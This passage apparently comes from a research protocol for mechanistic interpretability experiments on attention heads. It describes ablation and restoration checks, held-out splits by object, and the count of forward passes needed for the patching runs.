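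The restoration step ablates all eight heads and then gives one head its original output back. The experimenter repeats this with that head's output from the other question. If the original output brings back "red" on the "usually" question and the other output doesn't, the head's content matters. If both work equally well, the model may only need some normal output from that head. Restoring all eight original outputs should reproduce the intact model's logits exactly, which provides a quick check for software errors. This check would not catch code that ablates the wrong part of the vector, because restoring that same part would undo the mistake.

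For the last step, the experimenter must split the pairs by object, so that strawberries, for example, don't appear in both halves. The heads and the replacement means stay fixed. Testing a second dataset, such as questions about typical and unusual animal behaviour, takes about the same number of runs again, plus those needed to find usable pairs. A smaller effect there would limit the claim to questions about colour, but it wouldn't make the first result false.

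The whole protocol takes 389,200 passes, and patching and zeroing every head accounts for more than 85% of them. The random controls take about a tenth, so omitting them saves little. It is better to patch every head on 20 pairs first, then repeat the test on all 100 pairs for the top 100 heads. This reduces the patching passes to about a third, though it may miss heads that matter only for a few objects. The direct-contribution ranking that Li and colleagues used needs no extra passes, but it can miss early heads that affect the answer only through later components.
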